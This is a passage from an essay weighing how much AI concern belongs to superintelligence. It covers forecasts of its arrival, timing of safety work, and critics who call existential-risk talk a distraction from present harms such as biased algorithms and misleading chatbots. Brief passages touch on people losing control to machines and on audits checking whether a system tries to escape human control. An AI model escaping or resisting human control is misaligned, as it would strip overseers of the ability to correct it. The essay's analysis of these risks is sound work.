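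The last row depends on uncertainty about who will win a race to superintelligence. Before the winner is known, two countries may both prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on getting everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of them. This is true if the first 20% is worth more to the country than each later 20%, as it usually would be for people who want security and a good standard of living. A government that valued each additional galaxy equally would be indifferent. Countries that prefer to share would still need a way to hold the winner to the agreement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very hard.

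People can also influence what help they get from a superintelligence and when. They could train officials to use AI advice, decide whether advisers should refuse to help someone grab power, or make sure more than a few people have access to the best systems. These decisions concern weaker systems and existing institutions, but they affect what happens once a superintelligence exists.

None of this refutes the claim that an enormous amount of value depends on superintelligence, but it does show that the same value can be at stake in more than one issue. Suppose that a good superintelligence would make the future worth 100 units and a bad one would make it worth nothing, and that there is a 95% chance of a good one. If an engineered pandemic ended civilization first, the expected loss would be 95 units. So 100 units depend on how the superintelligence turns out, and 95 units, largely the same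 ones, depend on whether civilization survives long enough to build it. Most of the value is therefore at stake in both issues. It is also at stake in an attempt to seize power that decides who will control the superintelligence.

So even if Yudkowsky is right that most of the value at stake is in superintelligence, he can be wrong to infer that the most important questions about AI all concern it. If weaker systems and the people who use them largely settle the outcome before superintelligence arrives, the best chance to influence it comes earlier, in decisions about laboratory security, automated armies or who has access to AI. The argument would fail more completely if people permanently lost control to human-level machines and nobody ever built anything smarter, because superintelligence would play no part in the outcome. That would require machines doing most of the world's research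 to stop improving at about the human level.

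## Does it matter when superintelligence arrives?

If people can shape a superintelligence mainly through what they do before it exists, the time they have left seems to matter a great deal. But a late arrival wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that most of the value at stake depends on superintelligence if people ever build it.

Readers can easily take him to have shown two further things, which do depend on the date. The first is that work on superintelligence is worthwhile now, which requires that today's work still be useful when somebody builds the machine. In the formula for the marginal value of work, a distant date doesn't change the value at stake, but it can shrink the change in probability that each unit of effort produces. The second is that the work is urgent, meaning that a year of it now achieves more than a year of it later. Work that is worthwhile now may achieve just as much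 if it is done later.

On some views about whose lives count, even the claim about value depends partly on the date. For Bostrom, who gives future generations full weight, sixty years is negligible compared with a billion. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year values stakes sixty years away at only 55% of what they would be worth today. Someone who counts only people now alive would value them even less, since most of those people will be dead by then.

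### The message from the aliens

The best-known argument against dismissing a distant date comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who published it with three physicists. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) imagines that a superior alien civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on," but the four scientists thought the world was treating AI more or less this way, since little serious research on the risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. In Yudkowsky's version the aliens are sixty years away, and he says nobody would shrug at that, "Especially not if you had children." Mentioning children strengthens his case because many of his adult readers could expect to be dead in sixty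 years.

The comparison does show that distance in time alone is a bad reason for indifference, but it fits AI less well. The aliens are certainly coming and have said when, whereas superintelligence may never come and nobody knows the date. The uncertainty about whether it will come doesn't matter much, since governments would still prepare if astronomers thought there was a 75% chance that the message was genuine. The missing date causes more trouble. With sixty years' notice, planners could spend the first decades learning and training people and leave the detailed work until later, but they can't schedule the work that way without a date.

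A bigger difference is that people would be building the superintelligence themselves. Companies can slow down and governments can make them, whereas nobody on Earth can delay the aliens. Forecasts of AI therefore depend partly on what people decide. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

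The aliens also already have their goals, and preparing for a civilisation that can cross interstellar space might achieve nothing. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so its goals are not set, and its builders may be able to influence them. In this respect, there is more reason to prepare for AI than for the aliens.

But starting early only makes sense if early work can be useful, and the comparison doesn't show that it can. People who received the message could at least point telescopes at the sender. In 2015 nobody could observe a superintelligence or anything much like one. Yudkowsky admitted in the same essay that researchers therefore had no way to test proposed solutions. He still approved of people starting as early as possible, because the problem was so important. The problem's importance is a reason to hope that early work would be useful, but it isn't evidence that it would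 be.

### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking researchers for a date. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. A scientific society for AI researchers, the AAAI, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are people with long records of important work in the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied:

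| When they expected superintelligence | Number of Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years later | 6 | 7.5% |
| After more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity.

One of the 54 people who had answered "more than 25 years" was Russell, who had been warning about the danger for years. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers, and more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom's book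 also does not depend on an early date. He writes that "it is no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near, and he thought the experts he surveyed gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell say that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change. They add that his headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

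They are right that a question about dates can't show whether people expect a disaster. Their comparison with climate change is less convincing. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in 25 years, so scientists can estimate the effect of cutting emissions now. In 2016 nobody could say how much a year of AI safety research would help with a machine of unknown design. The 25% who answered "never" also matter more than the reply suggests, because they reject the premise that people will probably build such minds. Even so, treating that share as a 25% probability that superintelligence never arrives would lower the expected value at stake by only a quarter.

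Dafoe and Russell also warn against saying that a powerful technology will never work. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can also predict a technology far too early, as Good did when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. In a friendly reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that claims about risk should be based on data, and left time to settle the remaining disagreements.

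### How much of the work would survive

Suppose that research done today loses 2% of its remaining usefulness every year, because AI systems change and people find better methods. After 60 years, about 30% of it is left (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). If the loss is 5% a year, about 5% is left. Differences in stakes can outweigh even losses this large. The table compares this research with work that is just as likely to succeed and takes effect immediately, but addresses a problem with a thousandth as much value at stake.

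| Usefulness lost each year | Left after 25 years | Left after 60 years | Value after 60 years, compared with work on the smaller problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 30% | 300 times as much |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | 46 times as much |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | 1.8 times as much |
| 15% | 2% | 0.006% | 0.06 times as much |

A sixty-year wait cancels a thousandfold difference in stakes only if the yearly loss reaches about 11%. The wait is therefore a weak objection to working on superintelligence if the work is any good. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both projects are equally likely to succeed, and a sceptic would do better to challenge that.

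The same figures weaken the case for urgency. If research loses 2% of its value a year, an hour of research just before superintelligence arrives in sixty years is worth 3.4 hours now. Money invested over those sixty years at 2% above inflation would also buy 3.3 times as much research, if researchers' real pay stayed the same. A donor who knew that superintelligence was sixty years away could therefore achieve about 11 times as much by saving the money until the end, though funding research now might still be better than spending the money on something else.

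This assumes that all work loses value with age, but some doesn't. For example, if nobody trains researchers, the donor will have no one to hire in sixty years.

### What to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts work by whether it is worth more when done early or late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another danger was more serious, that regulation mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Through no fault of their own, they would have achieved less than if they had waited until they knew more.

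Ord sets several other effects against this. People heading in the wrong direction gain more by changing course sooner, so working out which problems matter should come early. Education and anything else that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable should also come early, because they then have longer to use the added ability. The same applies to building a movement, since new members recruit others. Ord thinks one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

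Ord was less sure about serial depth, his name for work that has to happen in a fixed order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is built, however many people are hired. If making a superintelligence safe takes a long chain of discoveries, each dependent on the one before, extra money can't make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most, and he doubted that the need for one outweighed the risk of working on the wrong thing.

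When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the most cited researchers in it gave 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought specific research might well have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. A fall to one tenth over that period is a loss of 6% to 9% a year, more than the 5% in the table. He allowed some exceptions, because early research can reveal whether a risk is real and can make a subject respectable enough for other academics to join.

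Neither figure rests on data, but some of what happened next fits them. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord remarks that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and no transformers, the design on which those models are based. Anyone doing detailed safety research in 2014 was therefore working on machines whose design nobody knew. When Ord first met Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of people, and governments compete for their advice. Ord also helped to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it has grown from its founders to more than 10,000 people since 2009. These are successes that Ord remembers, some of them his own, and movements that came to nothing are easier to forget. But they are still good examples of work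 that nobody could have done as well by starting late.

### The case for waiting

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why anyone should do more than build up general resources until the systems can be studied. Yudkowsky's admission that nobody could test solutions in 2015 supports waiting, and so does nearsightedness. Waiting also frees people to work on problems they can already see.

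Whether to delay research depends on how much more useful it would be later and how likely it is to come too late. Suppose research would be three times as useful in ten years, but there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives first and makes it too late. Waiting then has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the expected value of starting now. If the chance of being too late is 70%, waiting has 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 times the expected value, so it is better to start now. With Ord's factor of ten, waiting is better as long as the chance of being too late is below 90%. In 2014, when most experts expected superintelligence to be decades away, this was a strong argument for delaying specific technical research.

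Anyone who waits needs to know when to stop waiting. Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out whom "they" refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Etzioni says that if a machine passes the full Turing test, it is already too late. The post replies that society could hardly have working self-driving cars and AI doctors without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. This favours waiting, although those solutions might not work for much more capable systems.

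Some of these warning signs have already appeared. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and language models mastered the ambiguous sentences years ago. Under a plan to wait for such signs before acting, it would now be time to act.

Ord's objection to waiting is more general. He thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to go away until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He also objects to officials who hear that the date is uncertain and then choose whichever date suits them. They are like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because that is also a credible outcome.

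### Where forecasts stand

Forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), forecasters on Metaculus then gave an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, by 2041. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had just moved her median date for world-transforming AI from 2050 to 2040. Ord cites a graph in which Metaculus's average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

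The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 was much more cautious. To count as AGI in this survey, a system had to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

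Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the 2050 figure represents a less than even chance. Superintelligence would presumably come even later.

These dates may be too late. The same panel predicted the longest software tasks, measured by the time they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were between three and four hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes. The panel also gave its answers months before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem.

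Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. Almost everyone was wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but it took less than two years. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

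Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in its own survey was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. The biggest surprises came on tasks where a computer can check the answer. These surprises are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel did, but they can't show how long machines will take to master work that nobody can check.

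The shortest serious forecasts now have superintelligence, or something close to it, arriving as early as 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a leading company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and its guess that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. From this they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

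That relies heavily on a guess about causes, and METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3. The forecast may also change again soon. In March, Ord reported that one member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2030 for the same kind of expert-beating AI and gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should have a distribution roughly that wide, because too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident of a narrow range.

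### If it is no longer distant

Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, "short timelines" meant that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. In *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that people with short timelines said preparation could take decades and should start at once. People with long timelines saw no evidence that such systems would come in the next 30 years and wanted to work on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions instead. Many people who now defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. A reader objected that this is true only in technology circles, saying that a room full of computational physicists had laughed two months earlier when asked whether AI could soon replace them.

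Anyone who accepts the newer forecasts can no longer set superintelligence aside on the grounds that it is distant. On the shortest of these forecasts, it could even count as near-term AI, whose definition includes systems expected within a few years. Shorter timelines also weaken the case for waiting because the systems are already here to study, so researchers learn less by waiting. If there is a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, and a project would be too late once that happened, postponing it until 2028 makes sense only if the delay makes it at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as useful, depending on the probability. On the panel's dates, a project delayed by 13 years, until 2039, has only about a 20% chance of being too late.

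Ord warns against planning for the early dates alone. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have any influence keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, a PhD or a new organisation can still be someone's best option. The first person to reply to *Broad Timelines* on a forum for effective altruists disagrees. He gives AI an even chance of fully automating AI research within five years. He also thinks that effort aimed at early dates achieves more, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, the world will still look much as it does now, and a rushed transition is more dangerous. He says work designed for early dates tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work designed for late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for technical research on existing models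 but wrong for training people, which is useless if AI comes next year but may be the most valuable thing anyone can do if it comes in 2045.

An early date also raises the stakes for someone who cares only about people now alive. If superintelligence arrives by 2050, more than 6 billion of today's 8 billion people will probably still be alive to benefit from it or be killed by it. The date makes almost no difference to the stakes if all future generations count.

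Fast progress supports one premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that people will probably build minds far above the human level. Some people take it to vindicate the whole argument, but the date superintelligence arrives can neither confirm nor refute the claim that most of the value lies with it. Ord expects some people to treat the whole subject as discredited if 2027 passes without incident, because so many of them have heard that year mentioned. An uneventful 2027 would fairly discredit those who were confident about that year, but it would be a mistake to dismiss everyone else.

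## The objection that superintelligence distracts from present harms

Weaker AI systems are already doing damage, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, they gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of questions about voting logistics. ChatGPT got one in ten wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and Anthropic's Claude one in three. A few weeks later, an Anthropic model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

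Jobs are disappearing too. Worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Headcount was lower than a year earlier at each of the last eight quarter-ends, but at none of the 62 before them, going back to 2009. The fall coincides with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, where outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, the industry is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

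*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes an older case with clearer victims. The Dutch tax administration relied on risk profiles created with AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large sums back, which pushed the families into poverty.

Critics say that attention to superintelligence leaves less attention, money and political will for harms like these. The objection is strongest if one grants everything Yudkowsky says about the stakes. People know who is causing the present harms and often know how to stop them, and each year of delay adds victims. Nobody is sure what would prevent a disaster with superintelligence. If every hour that a minister or researcher spends on that disaster would otherwise have gone to the present harms, then talking about superintelligence definitely sets back work on those harms, while its benefit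 is uncertain. But the objection covers several different claims, and an answer to one often doesn't answer the others.

### Limited attention

Daniel Dennett complains about alarm calls over AI in *The Singularity* (2015), published in the same collection as Yudkowsky's essay. He compares the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend. He thinks the more pressing problem is that people are about to hand control to machines that can't think, and he describes the real danger as "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." Each step toward this makes good sense. Nobody does long sums on paper when a calculator is faster, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic program with a better record than any human is inviting a malpractice suit. But people credit such machines with more understanding than they have, and forget how to manage without them.

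Dennett's rival problem is therefore also a forecast rather than a present harm. The forecast has held up fairly well. A voter who trusts a chatbot about a registration deadline is giving it authority beyond its competence, although "clueless" poorly describes systems that solve famous problems in mathematics.

Mittelstadt and Wachter argue in *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from bias, misinformation and environmental damage. They give the example of a recruitment program that favours men for computing jobs because most of the computer experts in its data are men. They also say that a medium-sized data center uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had earlier called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum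 2016).

Häggström complains that Dennett changes the subject instead of giving a reason to think that an intelligence explosion won't happen. Such a reason is needed because calling a risk a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets, and that depends on how likely and how bad it is. Critics often use a dismissive label instead of arguing the point. Mittelstadt and Wachter write of science fiction, and Hanna and Bender, in a 2023 essay for Scientific American, contrast wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography with an "imagined" power to wipe out humanity. Mittelstadt and Wachter do also give a reason, which is that they thought AI was not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence. That view was common in 2023 and is much harder to defend now.

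Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, says that many other risks this century are more pressing and more probable than superintelligent machines, though he doesn't deny that such machines could be dangerous. This is a better version of the claim because we can respond to it by comparing probabilities.

### Limited money and talent

Time and money spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on present harms. As Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the objection in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a focus on unlikely but enormous risks takes talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mainly on marginalized communities. According to the objection, the result is "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative dangers.

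If present harms must wait until the danger from superintelligence has passed, the wait might never end. If that danger lasts for decades, people who lose a job or a home to a faulty system today could die before they get help. Short timelines would shorten the wait, but they also make it more tempting to put off dealing with present harms.

How much the victims of present harms lose when donors fund work on superintelligence depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. If donors give $100 million to this work and would otherwise have given it all to groups that fight biased algorithms, those groups lose $100 million. If only 10% would have gone to those groups, and the rest to malaria research and asteroid detection, they lose $10 million. Many people who fund work on superintelligence care about existential risk in general, so the second case is at least as plausible as the first.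 The same applies to talent, since a mathematician who leaves AI safety may go to a hedge fund rather than work on present harms.

### Who gains from the talk

Some critics think that talk of all-powerful AI does harm even if there is enough attention and money for every concern. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk argued that if AI looks like an all-powerful machine, countries compete to develop it first. According to the editorial, this competition encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation, which suits technology firms. It also feeds an arms race in military AI that could lead to a catastrophic war. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social consequences of AI, reproduces part of the editorial.

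Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, fear that talk of extinction will lead to the wrong kind of regulation. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by many researchers and company heads, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They point out that the company heads who signed were also proposing rules that would entrench their own power. As a hypothetical example, if every developer of advanced AI had to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a rival with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

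*Nature* expects fear of superintelligence to lead to too little regulation, while Lazar and colleagues expect it to lead to rules that protect the largest firms. Both could happen, in different countries or at different times. But anyone who says the fear "serves companies" should say which effect they mean, because a strict new law would count against *Nature*'s prediction and might confirm Lazar and colleagues'.

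Gebru, Bender and colleagues wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) responds to an open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They also say that phrases from the letter, such as "powerful digital minds", make people think there is a sentient being behind the text on the screen. People then trust the output too readily, and when something goes wrong they blame the machine rather than its builders, who are responsible. Dennett worries about the same misplaced trust, and on this argument talk of superintelligence is one of its causes.

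Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, reply that most of the signatories were academics who don't work for industry. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the statement a ploy. But the statement could still affect regulation, because sincere people can also help a company's lobbyists.

### Who sets the agenda

The *Nature* editorial also complains that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation while other communities are left out. It quotes Amba Kak, AI Now's director, who said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

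The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors. Jecker says that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a sexist algorithm will deny them a loan or that a racist one will keep them in prison, so they are likely to overlook such harms. She adds that they have a financial interest in what the public worries about. The paper cites a Stanford analysis which found that industry authors produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022.

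Gebru and colleagues name people who should have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. More recently, responding to President Trump's AI Action Plan, AI Now's Sarah Myers West said that the public should have a voice in "whether and under what conditions" people use AI. She said the technology was pushing down wages and harming the environment and community health (AI Now Institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*).

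This complaint is reasonable, but it supports widening the discussion of superintelligence rather than shortening it. Lazar and colleagues ask whether there is a democratic majority anywhere for creating godlike AI. Voters can't answer that unless somebody tells them what such systems might do. If newspapers and parliaments dropped the subject, the executives would keep discussing it among themselves and make the decision alone.

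### People already harmed

The last claim is moral. Gebru and colleagues say that the pause letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, and they list three: worker exploitation and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. Mittelstadt and Wachter write that a focus on imagined risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today. Both statements rest on the idea that people who are already being harmed have a claim on us that the possible victims of a machine that may never be built don't have.

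Lazar and colleagues rely more on urgency than on who the victims are. They accept that progress in 2023 may have made extinction more likely, but they think most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They argue that if the signatories had believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centers at once. Since they hadn't, Lazar and colleagues conclude that present risks should come first, because people can reduce those without waiting for a breakthrough.

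Urgency no longer clearly favours the present harms, because some forecasters now give a substantial chance that AI will surpass top human experts before 2028. But the point about company heads is stronger now, because several of them say publicly that their product could be catastrophic and continue to build it.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that critics mostly made the objection in newspapers and blog posts, and tried to write it out as a formal argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their version has two premises:

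1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: more hype and investment, technology executives who dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies that steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians who concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with present harms. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. For each supposed effect of this talk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

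| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Is the talk the cause? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear | Not necessarily, since money can pay for both kinds of work |
| Executives dominate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and others | More likely their existing wealth and power | It could, but companies in other industries do the same |
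| Companies steer discussion to the future | Limited evidence | Unlikely; OpenAI staff alleged that it used contracts to stop them from reporting risks | To some extent, if companies play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | Unlikely; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

They find the second premise weak as well, because one topic can gain attention and resources without another losing them. They conclude that the evidence mostly doesn't support the objection, though they concede there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about current harms might spend a safety budget on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

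Their point about causes is the most damaging to the objection. Technology firms have money and influence regardless of what anyone says about extinction, and tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their products by playing down the risks rather than exaggerating them. But a lack of evidence for a cause is only weak evidence against it, and the table covers a short period. We also can't infer much about politicians in general from a single governor's veto.

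The concession also deserves more weight than they give it. Their conclusion, as written, is only that the talk distracts, so *some* distraction is enough to make it true. They argue against the stronger claim that it distracts a lot. Whether it does has to be checked against records of attention, spending and legislation, and with experiments on readers.

Their reconstruction leaves out the moral claim, since both premises are about the effects of talking and not about what anyone owes to the people AI has harmed.

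### Worrying about two things at once

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who had both led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, answered *Nature* within weeks. Their *Nature and the Machines* (2023) calls it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Present harms and future risks may even be connected. If algorithms that addict people to their phones worsen a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, similarly say that the scarcity is only apparent and that AI safety is not an either-or matter.

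If a parliamentary committee holds a fixed 20 hearings on AI every year, each hearing on extinction replaces a hearing on something else. But if fear of extinction persuades the committee to hold 40 hearings and it divides them equally between extinction and present harms, present harms still get 20. Price and Connelly's reply is right about the second case and wrong about the first. Interest in a subject can grow a great deal over a few years, but a minister with only one meeting to give in a particular week has to choose which subject gets it.

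Price and Connelly's more serious complaint concerns the consequences of being wrong. They argue that in any hazardous activity, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2023) takes its title from this idea. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the recommendation to wait, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

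NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggest that a better standard for AI is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. They call this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, which is half a million times higher. Price and Connelly say that *Nature*'s editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to rule the danger out and were irresponsible to dismiss it as fearmongering, though they don't say that the worried experts are right.

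This refutes the advice to stop talking about superintelligence, but it helps less in deciding how much of a limited budget the subject should get. One of their own comparisons shows why. Hospitals give heart tests to many healthy people with chest pain, because a needless test does little harm and a missed heart attack can kill. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go, because a mistaken conviction ruins an innocent person. How readily we should raise an alarm therefore depends on whom a false alarm would hurt. A false alarm about superintelligence does little harm if attention is plentiful, but it has victims if it means that nobody repays the Dutch families or that the largest firms get the law they wanted. There would have to be an extremely large number of victims to justify silence about a one in twenty chance of extinction, but a smaller number could justify moving some money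 back to present harms.

### Measures that serve both aims

Brauner and Chan try to remove the conflict by tracing the harm to two main causes: engineers don't know how to design systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes organizations to use AI before they have checked it properly.

Their example of the first cause is a program that was supposed to allocate health care by need but used past spending to measure it. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program gave those patients less care than they needed. Yudkowsky's machine that fills the universe with smiley faces results from a similar mistake. In both cases the builders chose something measurable that usually accompanies what they wanted, and the system pursued that instead.

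They propose four kinds of measure:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data, for instance by monitoring who uses very large amounts of computing power and for what
- independent audits of AI companies, with common safety standards
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI in very dangerous roles such as lethal autonomous weapons
- less spending on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and social effects, with public money for researchers outside industry

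Auditors have found bias in facial recognition, and they could also check whether a system tries to escape human control. All four measures would strengthen regulation, which answers the claim that concern about superintelligence must weaken it. The first measure also partly answers the claim about a narrow group, since it gives the public more power over what companies build.

Richards and colleagues are sceptical of existential risk from AI but reach a similar conclusion. They argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that refocusing on present concerns could also counter longer-term dangers. They think a flawed system in control of nuclear weapons is more likely to kill millions of people than a superintelligent one is.

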